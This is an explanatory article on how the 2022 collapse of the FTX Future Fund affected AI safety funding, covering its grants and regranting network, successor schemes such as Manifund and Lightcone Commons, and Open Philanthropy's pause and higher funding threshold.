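# The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and the diversity of AI safety funding

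## The Future Fund and the other funders of AI safety in 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-run future, including research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders financed the fund, went bankrupt. Estimates of how much it promised AI safety projects in those nine months range from $20 million to $32 million, depending on who counted and where they stopped counting. The collapse left some researchers without money they had planned around, and others with money that FTX's creditors might want back. It also removed one of the field's few large funders, and a common interpretation is that AI safety research went back to depending on a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. How accurate that is depends on who else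 was funding the field and how much of the promised money the Future Fund actually paid.

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means designing systems that follow their users' intentions and behave in desirable ways. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, while others run experiments on language models, forecast how fast AI will develop or study how governments might regulate it. The funders discussed here worry mostly about catastrophes that very capable future systems might cause. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, therefore leaves out spending on privacy, fairness, disinformation and the labour market.

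By that definition, the field was small. The overview cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, that all AI safety spending in 2017 came to about $9 million. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020.

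### Who paid before the Future Fund

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to the overview, it had given about $336 million to AI safety by the start of 2025, or about 12% of all its giving. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average $1.67 million, because a few very large grants made up much of the total. In one of these, in 2021, Open Philanthropy promised $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Such grants make its yearly totals fluctuate, because the whole sum is counted in the year of the decision.

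The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came next. It mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, usually in two rounds a year. By the start of 2025 it had given about $53 million to AI safety. Its average grant was $274,000, about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's.

Individuals and very small groups were more likely to turn to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose median AI safety grant was $25,000. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists 27 grants worth $1.65 million, already more than the $1.4 million the fund had spent in all of 2020. Its managers hoped to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, and had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million of that. About 40% of the LTFF's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF made its own grant decisions, but much of its money came from the same few donors, so counting funders overstates how many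 separate sources of money the field had.

AI safety organizations had received large single gifts of cryptocurrency before FTX began funding the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, received two in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave tokens, which the institute sold for $15.6 million. The donor let it spend at most $2.5 million a year through 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. MIRI noted at the time that only one other gift it had received, Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million in 2020, was of similar size. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. The overview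 leaves this sum off its chart of the field's funding because it is so much larger than the rest.

MIRI sold the anonymous donor's tokens on receipt, so later changes in the tokens' price or the donor's fortune could not affect its budget. This difference from the Future Fund's grants later became important.

AI companies also funded their own safety research teams. The overview estimates that the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Conjecture and Anthropic (in which FTX had invested about $500 million) cost $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. This is a crude estimate, made by multiplying a guess at the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The staff numbers seem to date from 2023, so the figure for 2022 was probably lower. Outside researchers could not apply for this money. At the start of 2022, the realistic choices for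 someone at a university or working alone were Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF.

### A fund with $100 million to spend

The FTX Future Fund announced in late February 2022 that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The $100 million was for all its causes, which besides AI safety included pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself, but it was still twice the top of Ord's range for AI safety spending in 2020. The staff said they were especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

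The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX and said he had gone into finance to give his earnings away. His colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also contributed. Nick Beckstead was chief executive and worked with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined them by June.

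Beckstead had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy. The new fund copied Open Philanthropy's limit on what universities may charge for overheads, and its staff thanked colleagues there for their help. The Future Fund brought new money and made its own decisions, but its decision-makers came from the same small community. Any diversity it added came more from how it gave money away than from who worked there.

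The FTX Future Fund treated its first year as a test of funding methods. Under regranting, more than 100 people outside the staff each received a budget from which to recommend grants. The fund also held an open call, which gave anyone three weeks to apply, until 21 March. The staff chose some grants directly. In a progress report that June, the fund counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI.

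| Channel | All grants and investments | Total | For AI | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All channels | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the Future Fund's grants but only 15% of its money, less than either effective altruism ($34 million) or pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). The fund supported AI safety mostly through regrantors, who were responsible for nearly four in five of the AI grants and more than half of the AI money. Across the whole portfolio, by contrast, the staff's own choices made up more than half of the spending. The columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.

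The open call disappointed the staff. They received more than 1,700 applications and approved 4%. They had hoped to attract founders of technology companies and other people new to these causes, but most of the applications that interested them came from people who already worked on the problems or belonged to the effective altruism movement. One reader commented under the June report that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to prepare a fundable plan, which seems a fair objection. One exception was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who applied for money to work on alignment theory. The staff singled out his application as one they would otherwise not have considered.

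The fund's staff had no plans to repeat the call soon because it had taken about twice as much of their time as they had hoped. From the end of March, a researcher who wanted money from the fund had to come to the attention of a regrantor or the staff.

The Future Fund's staff had expected that most of the best grants they picked themselves would be funded by someone else anyway, and by June they saw no reason to change their minds. If they were right, losing these grants did less damage per dollar than losing the regranting money.

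### Promises and payments

These figures are all commitments, meaning sums that the fund had agreed to give, whether or not it had yet paid them. The difference between commitments and payments usually gets little attention, but it is central here because the fund went bankrupt within nine months, making its unpaid commitments worthless.

Recipients can receive less than a funder committed for several reasons. Some of the Future Fund's grants had ceilings rather than fixed amounts. For example, the June report describes the grant to ML Safety Scholars, a summer course, as "up to" $490,000. Other grants paid for two or three years of work, and funders often pay such grants in instalments. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) describes a $5 million grant paid this way to ProPublica, a news organisation, by another of Bankman-Fried's foundations. ProPublica received the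 first instalment in February 2022. The rest was due in April 2023 and April 2024, but the foundation put it on hold when FTX failed.

Recipients could also decline grants. The Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global problems. Our World in Data's trustees checked the donor and turned the money down, and its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that it had not received any of the money and would not. A total based on the fund's announcements would still include the full $7.5 million.

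This affects how to read the totals for later in the year. Kahn reports that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), from the trade-news site ChainCatcher, gives the same $160 million as the staff's commitments alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. Regrantors had reached about $31 million by June, so $50 million by September is believable, but it is unclear whether the $160 million already includes it. The *Future Fund* page on the EA Forum, part of a reference work on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives a lower total of around $100 million in grants over the fund's whole existence.

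The overview estimates that the Future Fund donated $32 million to AI safety alone between February and August 2022, which is coincidentally the same as its estimate for company teams. The estimate comes from the fund's grant database and stops at 1 August, because the bankruptcy meant later payments might have to be returned. The overview warns that the figure could be too high if the fund never completed many of the grants, so the $32 million is best read as a ceiling on what AI safety projects received from grants made in those months.

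### What the AI grants were for

The Future Fund published many of its grants on its website, with a sentence or two on the purpose of each. These descriptions are detailed enough to sort the AI grants roughly by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Grants listed | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental research | 7 | $7.4 million | Ought, $5 million |
| Mathematical theory | 3 | $2.0 million | Lionel Levine, Cornell, $1.5 million |
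| Forecasting and policy | 5 | $1.9 million | Federation of American Scientists, $1 million |
| Training | 6 | $1.2 million | ML Safety Scholars, $490,000 |
| Prizes | 6 | $0.6 million | Inverse Scaling Prize, $250,000 |
| Individuals | 6 | $0.2 million | David Xu, $50,000 |

The 33 grants total about $13.4 million. More than a third of that went to one organisation, Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Excluding Ought, experimental research received $2.4 million, hardly more than mathematical theory. Grants also went to university research groups at Cornell, Berkeley, Utah, Columbia, Cambridge and Chalmers in Sweden.

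Some of these classifications are judgement calls. The theory row includes $320,000 for ALTER, an Israeli organisation that also planned to work on policy against biological risks, and the policy row includes a grant that covered immigration as well as AI. The table leaves out $300,000 for a book by Brian Christian on human values and AI, and a few grants in which AI was one of several themes.

A larger problem is that the list is incomplete. By June the fund had counted 76 AI grants worth about $20 million. The list seems to include nearly all the AI grants from the open call, $4.9 million out of roughly $5 million. But it omits the one AI grant that the staff chose themselves, worth $5 million, and most of the small regrants. The June report mentions more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students, mainly to do research or study in AI safety over the summer, and no AI grant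 on the list is that small. The row for individuals is therefore certainly too low, and it may be the least accurate row in terms of the number of people supported.

The list doesn't show when the grants were made either. Every grant in the surviving data file is dated 27 July 2022, but the fund must have made many of them earlier, because the June report had already described them. Grants could also disappear from the website. A reader of the launch announcement pointed out that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, a group that helps start new charities, was listed on 31 August but later gone, and asked what had happened to it.

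### November 2022

FTX collapsed over ten days, and it failed because of its ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. In its complaint against him, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged that FTX had let Alameda borrow billions of dollars of customers' money. Alameda's collateral consisted largely of tokens that FTX and Bankman-Fried had issued, mainly one called FTT, so if the price of FTT fell, FTX could not get its customers' money back.

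- **2 November.** The news site CoinDesk reported, from a leaked balance sheet, that Alameda held a large part of its assets in FTT.
- **6 November.** Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, said that Binance would sell its own FTT, worth more than $500 million. FTX's customers began to pull out their money.
- **7 November.** Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX was fine and did not invest its clients' assets. The SEC calls the statement false, and he later deleted it.
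- **8 November.** FTX stopped all withdrawals and FTT lost about 80% of its value. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy the exchange.
- **9 November.** Binance looked at the books and walked away. Bankman-Fried was by now asking other investors to cover a gap of about $8 billion.
- **10 November.** A regulator in the Bahamas, where FTX had its base, froze its assets, as Zahn (2022), in *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*, records. The Future Fund's whole team resigned the same day. In their open letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of those it had committed to. (Kahn dates the resignations to Friday the 11th, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, had already reported them early that morning as Thursday's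 news.)
- **11 November.** Bankman-Fried resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy together with about 100 affiliated companies. John J. Ray III, who had taken the energy company Enron through its own bankruptcy, became chief executive, with the task of recovering as much money as possible.

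## The regranting network and the schemes that followed it

When the Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, more than 100 people outside the fund lost the budgets they had used to recommend grants. These regrantors had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants by June, so the field lost most of the separate decisions about AI that the fund had added. Later schemes rebuilt parts of the network, but none handled a comparable sum until 2026.

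### How regranting worked

The fund started its regranting programme with a pilot of about 20 people in late February 2022. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them to use by the end of September. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more small ones than large. More than 60 other people became grant recommenders, who had no budget but could submit ideas on a short form and expect the staff to give their opinion some weight. The staff wanted to try several versions of the programme, so they assigned people to them partly at random.

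In its launch announcement, the Future Fund (2022) said it was looking for regrantors with good ideas for grants that its own staff would probably miss. It preferred people who could not easily get money elsewhere, and expected that many of the effective altruists its staff most admired would receive no budget. Anyone could apply to be a regrantor or suggest someone else.

Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, talk to potential recipients and judge whether the work was worth paying for before sending a recommendation to the fund. The fund's staff mainly checked whether the grant could do harm, whether the regrantor had a conflict of interest, and whether the grant fitted the fund's charitable purpose and tax status. Staff were less willing to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because the aim was to find new opportunities. Staff usually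 decided within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the recipient.

Fast approval sometimes changed what people did. One regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay for him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

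The Future Fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave away and how good the grants were, and it could top up the budgets of active regrantors. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund itself later supported the same project. This rewarded regrantors for finding promising projects early, but it also gave them a reason to choose projects that the staff would like, even though the programme was meant to bring in other points of view.

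### What the regrantors had done by June

By mid-June, about ten weeks after the expansion, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments totaling $31 million. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000 each and totaled about $2 million, while eleven grants of $500,000 or more totaled about $23 million. Ought received $5 million, nearly half of the $11 million for AI, and the other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000.

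More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. So at most a few dozen people made the AI grants, far fewer than were in the network.

It is also unclear how far the regrantors' judgement differed from the staff's. The FTX Future Fund reported that it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects its regrantors found. But it also said that, for about 80% of the money, it would probably have been happy to make the grant without deferring to the regrantor. The network's main contribution was to find projects. The regrantor's opinion clearly mattered more than the staff's only for the remaining fifth, about $6 million across all causes. The network could therefore help a researcher whom no funder had heard of, but it offered less than its size implied to someone whose ideas the staff thought were wrong.

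The staff liked regranting best of the methods they had tried. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, although, as one reader pointed out, the comparison may not include regrantors' hours. They planned to review the programme systematically after it ended. FTX collapsed a few weeks after the trial was due to finish, and no such review seems to have been published.

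The loss of the review matters because the fund had built an experiment into the programme. Another reader of the June report had suggested using the random element to learn what makes a good grantmaker, as economists study judges in courts that assign cases at random. That would have required someone to return to the grants a few years later and assess the rejected applications too. The main surviving evidence on the programme is the staff's impression of it after ten weeks.

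### Arguments for and against

Supporters of regranting argue that a foundation's small staff knows only so many people and subjects, whereas a researcher may know which student in the next office is about to run out of money. Many regrantors can also work at the same time, and one person can decide faster than a committee. In its later fundraising, the regranting platform Manifund added that, because of diminishing returns, the best $100,000 of grants an amateur can think of may well beat the last $100,000 in a professional's portfolio.

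The most common complaint was that the fund would not publish the names of its regrantors. When a reader of the June report asked for a list sorted by subject, other readers defended the policy because they expected that applicants would otherwise flood the regrantors with requests and tailor proposals to each person's known tastes. One of them had heard from a former grantmaker who left the job partly because of flattery. This commenter accepted that private regrantors carried risks of nepotism and weak accountability, but thought these were smaller and said the open call had previously balanced them.

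By June that balance had gone. The open call was over, and the fund had also withdrawn its public forms for recommending grants or expressing interest. Outsiders had no form to fill in and didn't know which regrantors to contact. I find the case for hiding the names much weaker then, because secrecy favoured people who already knew a regrantor.

Another worry was that if 100 people can each approve a project, a harmful one needs only one supporter who misjudges it. Staff checked recommendations to guard against this. They reported that few had looked harmful, but admitted that their caution might also have blocked some good ones. A reader who had worked on the LTFF and seen the FTX programme preferred the LTFF's method, in which several managers score each application and the fund averages their votes. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, replied that teamwork has drawbacks too, and that for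 grants below about $20,000 he would rather move fast.

Favouritism is harder to assess because the regrantors' names were hidden. The staff screened for conflicts of interest, but outsiders could not tell how well the screening worked. They also could not check whether the regrantors came from a wider circle than the staff did, as the launch announcement had promised.

These objections were all about who chose the grants, but the programme ended because of its funding. Every regrantor's budget came from FTX's founders, so all the budgets disappeared together.

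### Lightspeed Grants and Manifund

Two smaller schemes appeared in 2023. Lightspeed Grants was run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and planned to give away $5 million in its first round. About five evaluators would judge the applications. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million on a form meant to take an hour or two. They would hear back within 60 days, or within 14 if they needed an urgent answer.

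Its organiser, Oliver Habryka, wanted to stop donors from waiting to see whether someone else would fund a project first. Each evaluator listed the projects in the order they would fund them, and a program worked out how to share the costs. If four evaluators each wanted to give the same organisation $1,000, for example, it would receive $1,000 and each evaluator would get $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until there was nothing left to refund.

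Lightspeed gave applicants a faster route to funding and a few more judges, but most of its money came from Jaan Tallinn, who was already the field's second-largest donor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* therefore counts Lightspeed's grants as part of SFF's total.

Manifund copied the Future Fund's model more directly. The two were connected through Chen, who had co-founded Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million on a regrantor's recommendation. At its launch, Manifund had about $2 million to distribute over six months, including $1.5 million from one anonymous donor. It gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each and expected most grants to take less than two weeks.

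Chen changed two things that critics had disliked. Manifund published every grant, naming the regrantor and recipient and giving the reasons for the decision. It also did not pay its regrantors at first, because Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives and looked bad. Manifund's staff could veto grants, as the Future Fund's staff could, but Manifund promised to defer strongly to regrantors. Regrantors could fund their own projects if these passed closer scrutiny.

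Publishing the names quickly led to a complaint of favouritism, which no outsider would have known enough to make under the Future Fund's rules. An anonymous reader objected that one of the $50,000 budgets had gone to Chen's partner, who was young and had little experience. Chen replied that they were now married, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her to build the website, and that they both had budgets so that they could test it themselves. The critic still found the arrangement a little odd but accepted much of the explanation.

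Despite its openness, Manifund moved less money in its first week than it had hoped, according to *What we're funding (week 1)*. Chen had already named slow grantmaking as one of his main concerns. The programme was running more smoothly by its 2025 round, when it had raised $2.25 million and could get money into a recipient's bank account in under a week (Manifund 2025). It also steered regrantors away from projects that Open Philanthropy already knew about, since funding those would mostly save Open Philanthropy money.

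Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the programme, lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 2023 to mid-2026, about a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors had committed by June 2022. The 2025 round accounts for 146 of the grants and $2.0 million, and all but ten of those grants were below $50,000. Manifund gave away about as much that year as the Future Fund had committed through its 110 smallest regrants in under four months, so even the part of the network that needed the least money to replace took years to rebuild.

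The strongest example of a successful grant in Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal for donations, is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, in August 2023. They were its first funders, though not its largest, as Richardson (2025) notes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the entire regranting budget to date.

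The example shows that regrantors can spot an organisation early. But the calculation measures success by what Coefficient Giving later chose to fund, so it leaves out good work that Coefficient Giving would turn down, which is where a separate judge matters most. The appeal also presents a selection of the best results, while Richardson's review includes grants that turned out to be poor fits.

Manifund's public lists also show that its regrantors come largely from one social network. The 2025 regrantors included staff of Google DeepMind and of the safety organisations Apollo Research and METR, and several had received Manifund grants themselves. The candidates in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) include Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, both formerly on the Future Fund's staff. Manifund says it wants more people from other fields, countries and age groups, but the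 only person it lists in that category is a student on leave from college to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre that also employs a past regrantor. In response to the general objection, Manifund says that people within the field still disagree and know different researchers, which is true but does little to help a researcher whom none of them knows.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched a much larger scheme, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. It lets several donors share one pool of applications and one set of evaluators, using nearly the same method as Lightspeed Grants. Donors decide which evaluators to trust and how much money each can direct, or choose projects themselves. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%.

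Habryka first expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November the expected total had risen to about $45 million and the number of evaluators had risen to fifteen, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Lightcone Commons had not yet published its results, but Manifold Markets had announced that it would receive $275,000.

The July list of donors came to about $24 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million, on condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $5 million between them. About $2 million was to come from the LTFF, which announced in August that it was closing, so this was existing money being moved. The later list includes no anonymous donors and gives few amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $45 million comes from people who were not already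 funding the field.

Having several donors protects recipients against the failure of any one of them. Lightcone Commons lets donors withdraw until the end of a round, when they must commit to paying within two months. If a donor breaks that promise, Lightcone Commons bars them and tries to find a replacement, an arrangement the Future Fund's recipients did not have.

The scheme's approach to harmful grants is the opposite of the Future Fund's. No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, although Lightcone may refuse to handle the payment. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to share costs where they can and otherwise act separately. This gives unusual ideas a better chance of being funded but leaves less protection against a single bad judgement.

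The process is still slow. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and applicants were due to hear back around 23 October. A reader complained that rounds every three months could mean waiting up to five months. Habryka replied that the average wait would be closer to two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. Donors can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project receives in the next round goes back into that person's budget.

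In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator who blogs as thezvi, described why judging at this scale is difficult. He and his colleagues faced more than 200 applications in SFF's 2026 round, and the 30 hours SFF expected them to spend were far too few. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they do not know, so an applicant may get serious attention from only a few of the fifteen evaluators. Mowshowitz also worried that control over money could distort his conversations and thinking, a danger defenders of the Future Fund's secrecy had also raised, though he had not found this to be a problem in four rounds with SFF.

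| Scheme | Money | People choosing grants | Speed | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regranting, 2022 | Over $100 million set aside; $31 million committed by mid-June | Over 100, fewer than half active by June | Approval usually within 72 hours | FTX's founders |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $5 million planned | About 5 | 14 to 60 days | Jaan Tallinn |
| Manifund, 2023 | About $2 million | 14 | Under two weeks expected | An anonymous donor |
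| Manifund, 2025 round | $2.0 million | 13 | Under a week when needed | Private donors |
| Lightcone Commons, first round, 2026 | About $45 million expected | 15 | About two months | Several, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |

Manifund's launch post put the Future Fund's regranting at about $100 million, but that was roughly the amount set aside. The reported figure for September 2022 was a little over $50 million across all causes. The first round of Lightcone Commons is therefore close to the original program in dollar size, though far fewer people decide where the money goes.

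SFF's Speculation Grants programme is the closest successor in form to the Future Fund's regranting network, though people rarely compare the two. It gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve fast grants between SFF's main rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

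## Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher funding threshold

Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative for researchers who lost Future Fund money, because it was the only other funder large enough to take over many of their projects at once. It had no money in FTX, but within days of the exchange's failure it paused most new grants in the same areas. The collapse therefore also delayed grants to people who had never dealt with the Future Fund.

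Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, announced in a post that the organization was pausing new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy called this work longtermist, meaning it aimed to improve the long-run future, mostly by reducing risks of global catastrophe. Karnofsky hoped to end the pause within about a month. During the pause, people could still apply, but staff would not evaluate most applications.

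During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still pay what it had already promised and give its core grantees enough to avoid costly disruptions. It would also make new grants that were urgent and very likely to meet a stricter standard, especially small ones. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists grants of $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center and $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, both dated November 2022, though staff may have agreed to these before the announcement.

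Karnofsky reasoned that if the Future Fund's recipients turned to Open Philanthropy for money, it would have more projects to choose from and would have to reject a larger share of them. Open Philanthropy had no exact formula for its "bar", the lowest value for money a funder will accept. It gave staff only general guidance on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject. Karnofsky knew that the bar had to rise but not by how much.

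### The call for affected grantees

In the same month, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people and organisations affected by the Future Fund's collapse. They could apply if they had never received some or all of their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Those with less direct losses could also apply, such as someone who had expected a share of another organisation's Future Fund grant. Applicants did not need to be about to run out of money.

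Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was short and served mainly to sort requests by urgency. One applicant reported that the instructions were to write nothing new and to attach what applicants had already sent to the Future Fund. Staff aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for those with an earlier deadline, but warned they might take longer.

Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications to the call by the same standard as its other longtermist applications, while taking into account the benefits of stability and continuity. It expected to reject some, "possibly a sizeable fraction", and declined to guarantee that it would cover money that FTX's creditors might reclaim. One reader thought such a guarantee could backfire by giving creditors more reason to sue grantees with little money of their own, such as graduate students.

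Other donors could take part if they were considering giving more than $250,000. Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy later opened this to anyone giving a six-figure sum. These donors could contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. Forwarding was better for the diversity of funding because it let someone other than Open Philanthropy make the decision. Stern also extended the deadline from 21 January to 1 June 2023.

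It is hard to say how much of the lost funding the call replaced. The only total Open Philanthropy has published is $753,162, for plans to help individual Future Fund grantees move on in their careers. It lists grants to organisations separately and does not add them up. It does not seem to have published the number of applicants or the overall sum, and a reader who asked about the grants five months after the call got no public reply.

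The $753,162 is less than 4% of the roughly $20 million that the Future Fund had committed to AI by June 2022. That percentage is not the share of lost AI funding that was replaced, because the $753,162 covers several causes and excludes organisations. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for technical AI safety spent the first months after the collapse almost entirely on affected applicants, largely academics who led research groups, so the support for research may have been much larger. However, a career-transition grant helps a person find something else to do and does not necessarily allow their project to continue.

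### How Open Philanthropy set the new threshold

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (30 January 2023), Karnofsky explained what had replaced it. Staff had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, and some made by FTX's funders. They were supposed to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two.

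Each team's leader ranked its grants, using rough impact estimates and a good deal of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. Some large grants appeared in several parts, because the first $1 million given to an organisation may do much more good than the next. Karnofsky then divided the ranking into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and worked out what it would have cost to fund everything down to each tier.

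To decide how far down the list to go, staff estimated how much they could spend each year if the money was to last between 20 and 50 years. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, earns 5% a year after inflation and spends $8 million a year. In the first year it earns $5 million and ends with $97 million. In the second it earns only $4.85 million, so its capital falls a little faster, and after about 20 years nothing is left. In general, if the return is *r* and the foundation spends a fixed share *s* of its initial capital each year, the money lasts for

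*n* = ln(*s* / (*s* − *r*)) / ln(1 + *r*) years.

With a 5% return, spending 5.5% a year makes the money last about 50 years, and spending slightly under 5% makes it last forever. Stretching the money from 20 years to 50 means spending only about a third less each year, a difference Karnofsky considered fairly small.

Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, as well as tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when they took little time to investigate. About 40% of its own longtermist spending over the 18 months fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the spending would have met the new threshold. He added that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants.

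These are shares of money, and the share of projects could be very different. One reader counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million in total. The smallest was $2,400, and the ten largest came to $129 million, or 55% of the total. If 55% of the money passed, the number of grants that passed could in principle be ten or well over a hundred. Another reader asked how the change affected individuals compared with organisations, but Karnofsky's post doesn't include that breakdown.

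The percentages also exclude grants by FTX's funders, because Karnofsky thought the figures would be easier to interpret without them. Open Philanthropy had therefore judged some of these grants, but outsiders never learned how many it thought worth continuing.

Karnofsky wrote that longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. If that rate was 8% of the capital, Open Philanthropy was starting at about 4%, less than the capital would earn at a 5% return. On these figures, it could have afforded a lower threshold in 2023. It set a high one because it expected the number of good projects to grow faster than its money over the next few years.

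### How the loss spread to other projects

In a made-up example, six projects cost $2 million each. Open Philanthropy has $8 million and supports A, C, D and F, while the Future Fund supports B and E. The scores stand for the good each dollar does.

| Project | Original funder | Value per dollar | If the Future Fund closes | If Open Philanthropy's budget falls to $6 million | If both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
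| A | Open Philanthropy | 10 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| B | Future Fund | 8 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| C | Open Philanthropy | 7 | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| D | Open Philanthropy | 5 | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| E | Future Fund | 4 | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| F | Open Philanthropy | 3 | Ends | Ends | Ends |

When the Future Fund closes, Open Philanthropy can still pay for four projects, but B is now one of the best four available to it. B replaces F, which never received money from FTX. Open Philanthropy's threshold rises from 3 to 5, even though its spending hasn't changed. Anyone counting only the Future Fund's former recipients would find that one of the two had survived, but would miss that F had been displaced.

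Open Philanthropy could also give a project a smaller grant instead of rejecting it. Karnofsky told readers to expect Open Philanthropy to discontinue more funding than usual, but to give organisations time to plan. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so these losses would not be visible in the total. Projects that Open Philanthropy turned down could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but it had also become more selective. According to the LTFF's *April 2023* (2023) report, its new threshold would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants, based on its own ratings.

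### Falling assets and a growing field

Open Philanthropy was also losing money. Alexander Berger, its other chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. One large cause was the fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Yet Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021. As a share of its year-end assets, its giving had roughly tripled, so it would have had to rethink its funding threshold even if FTX had survived.

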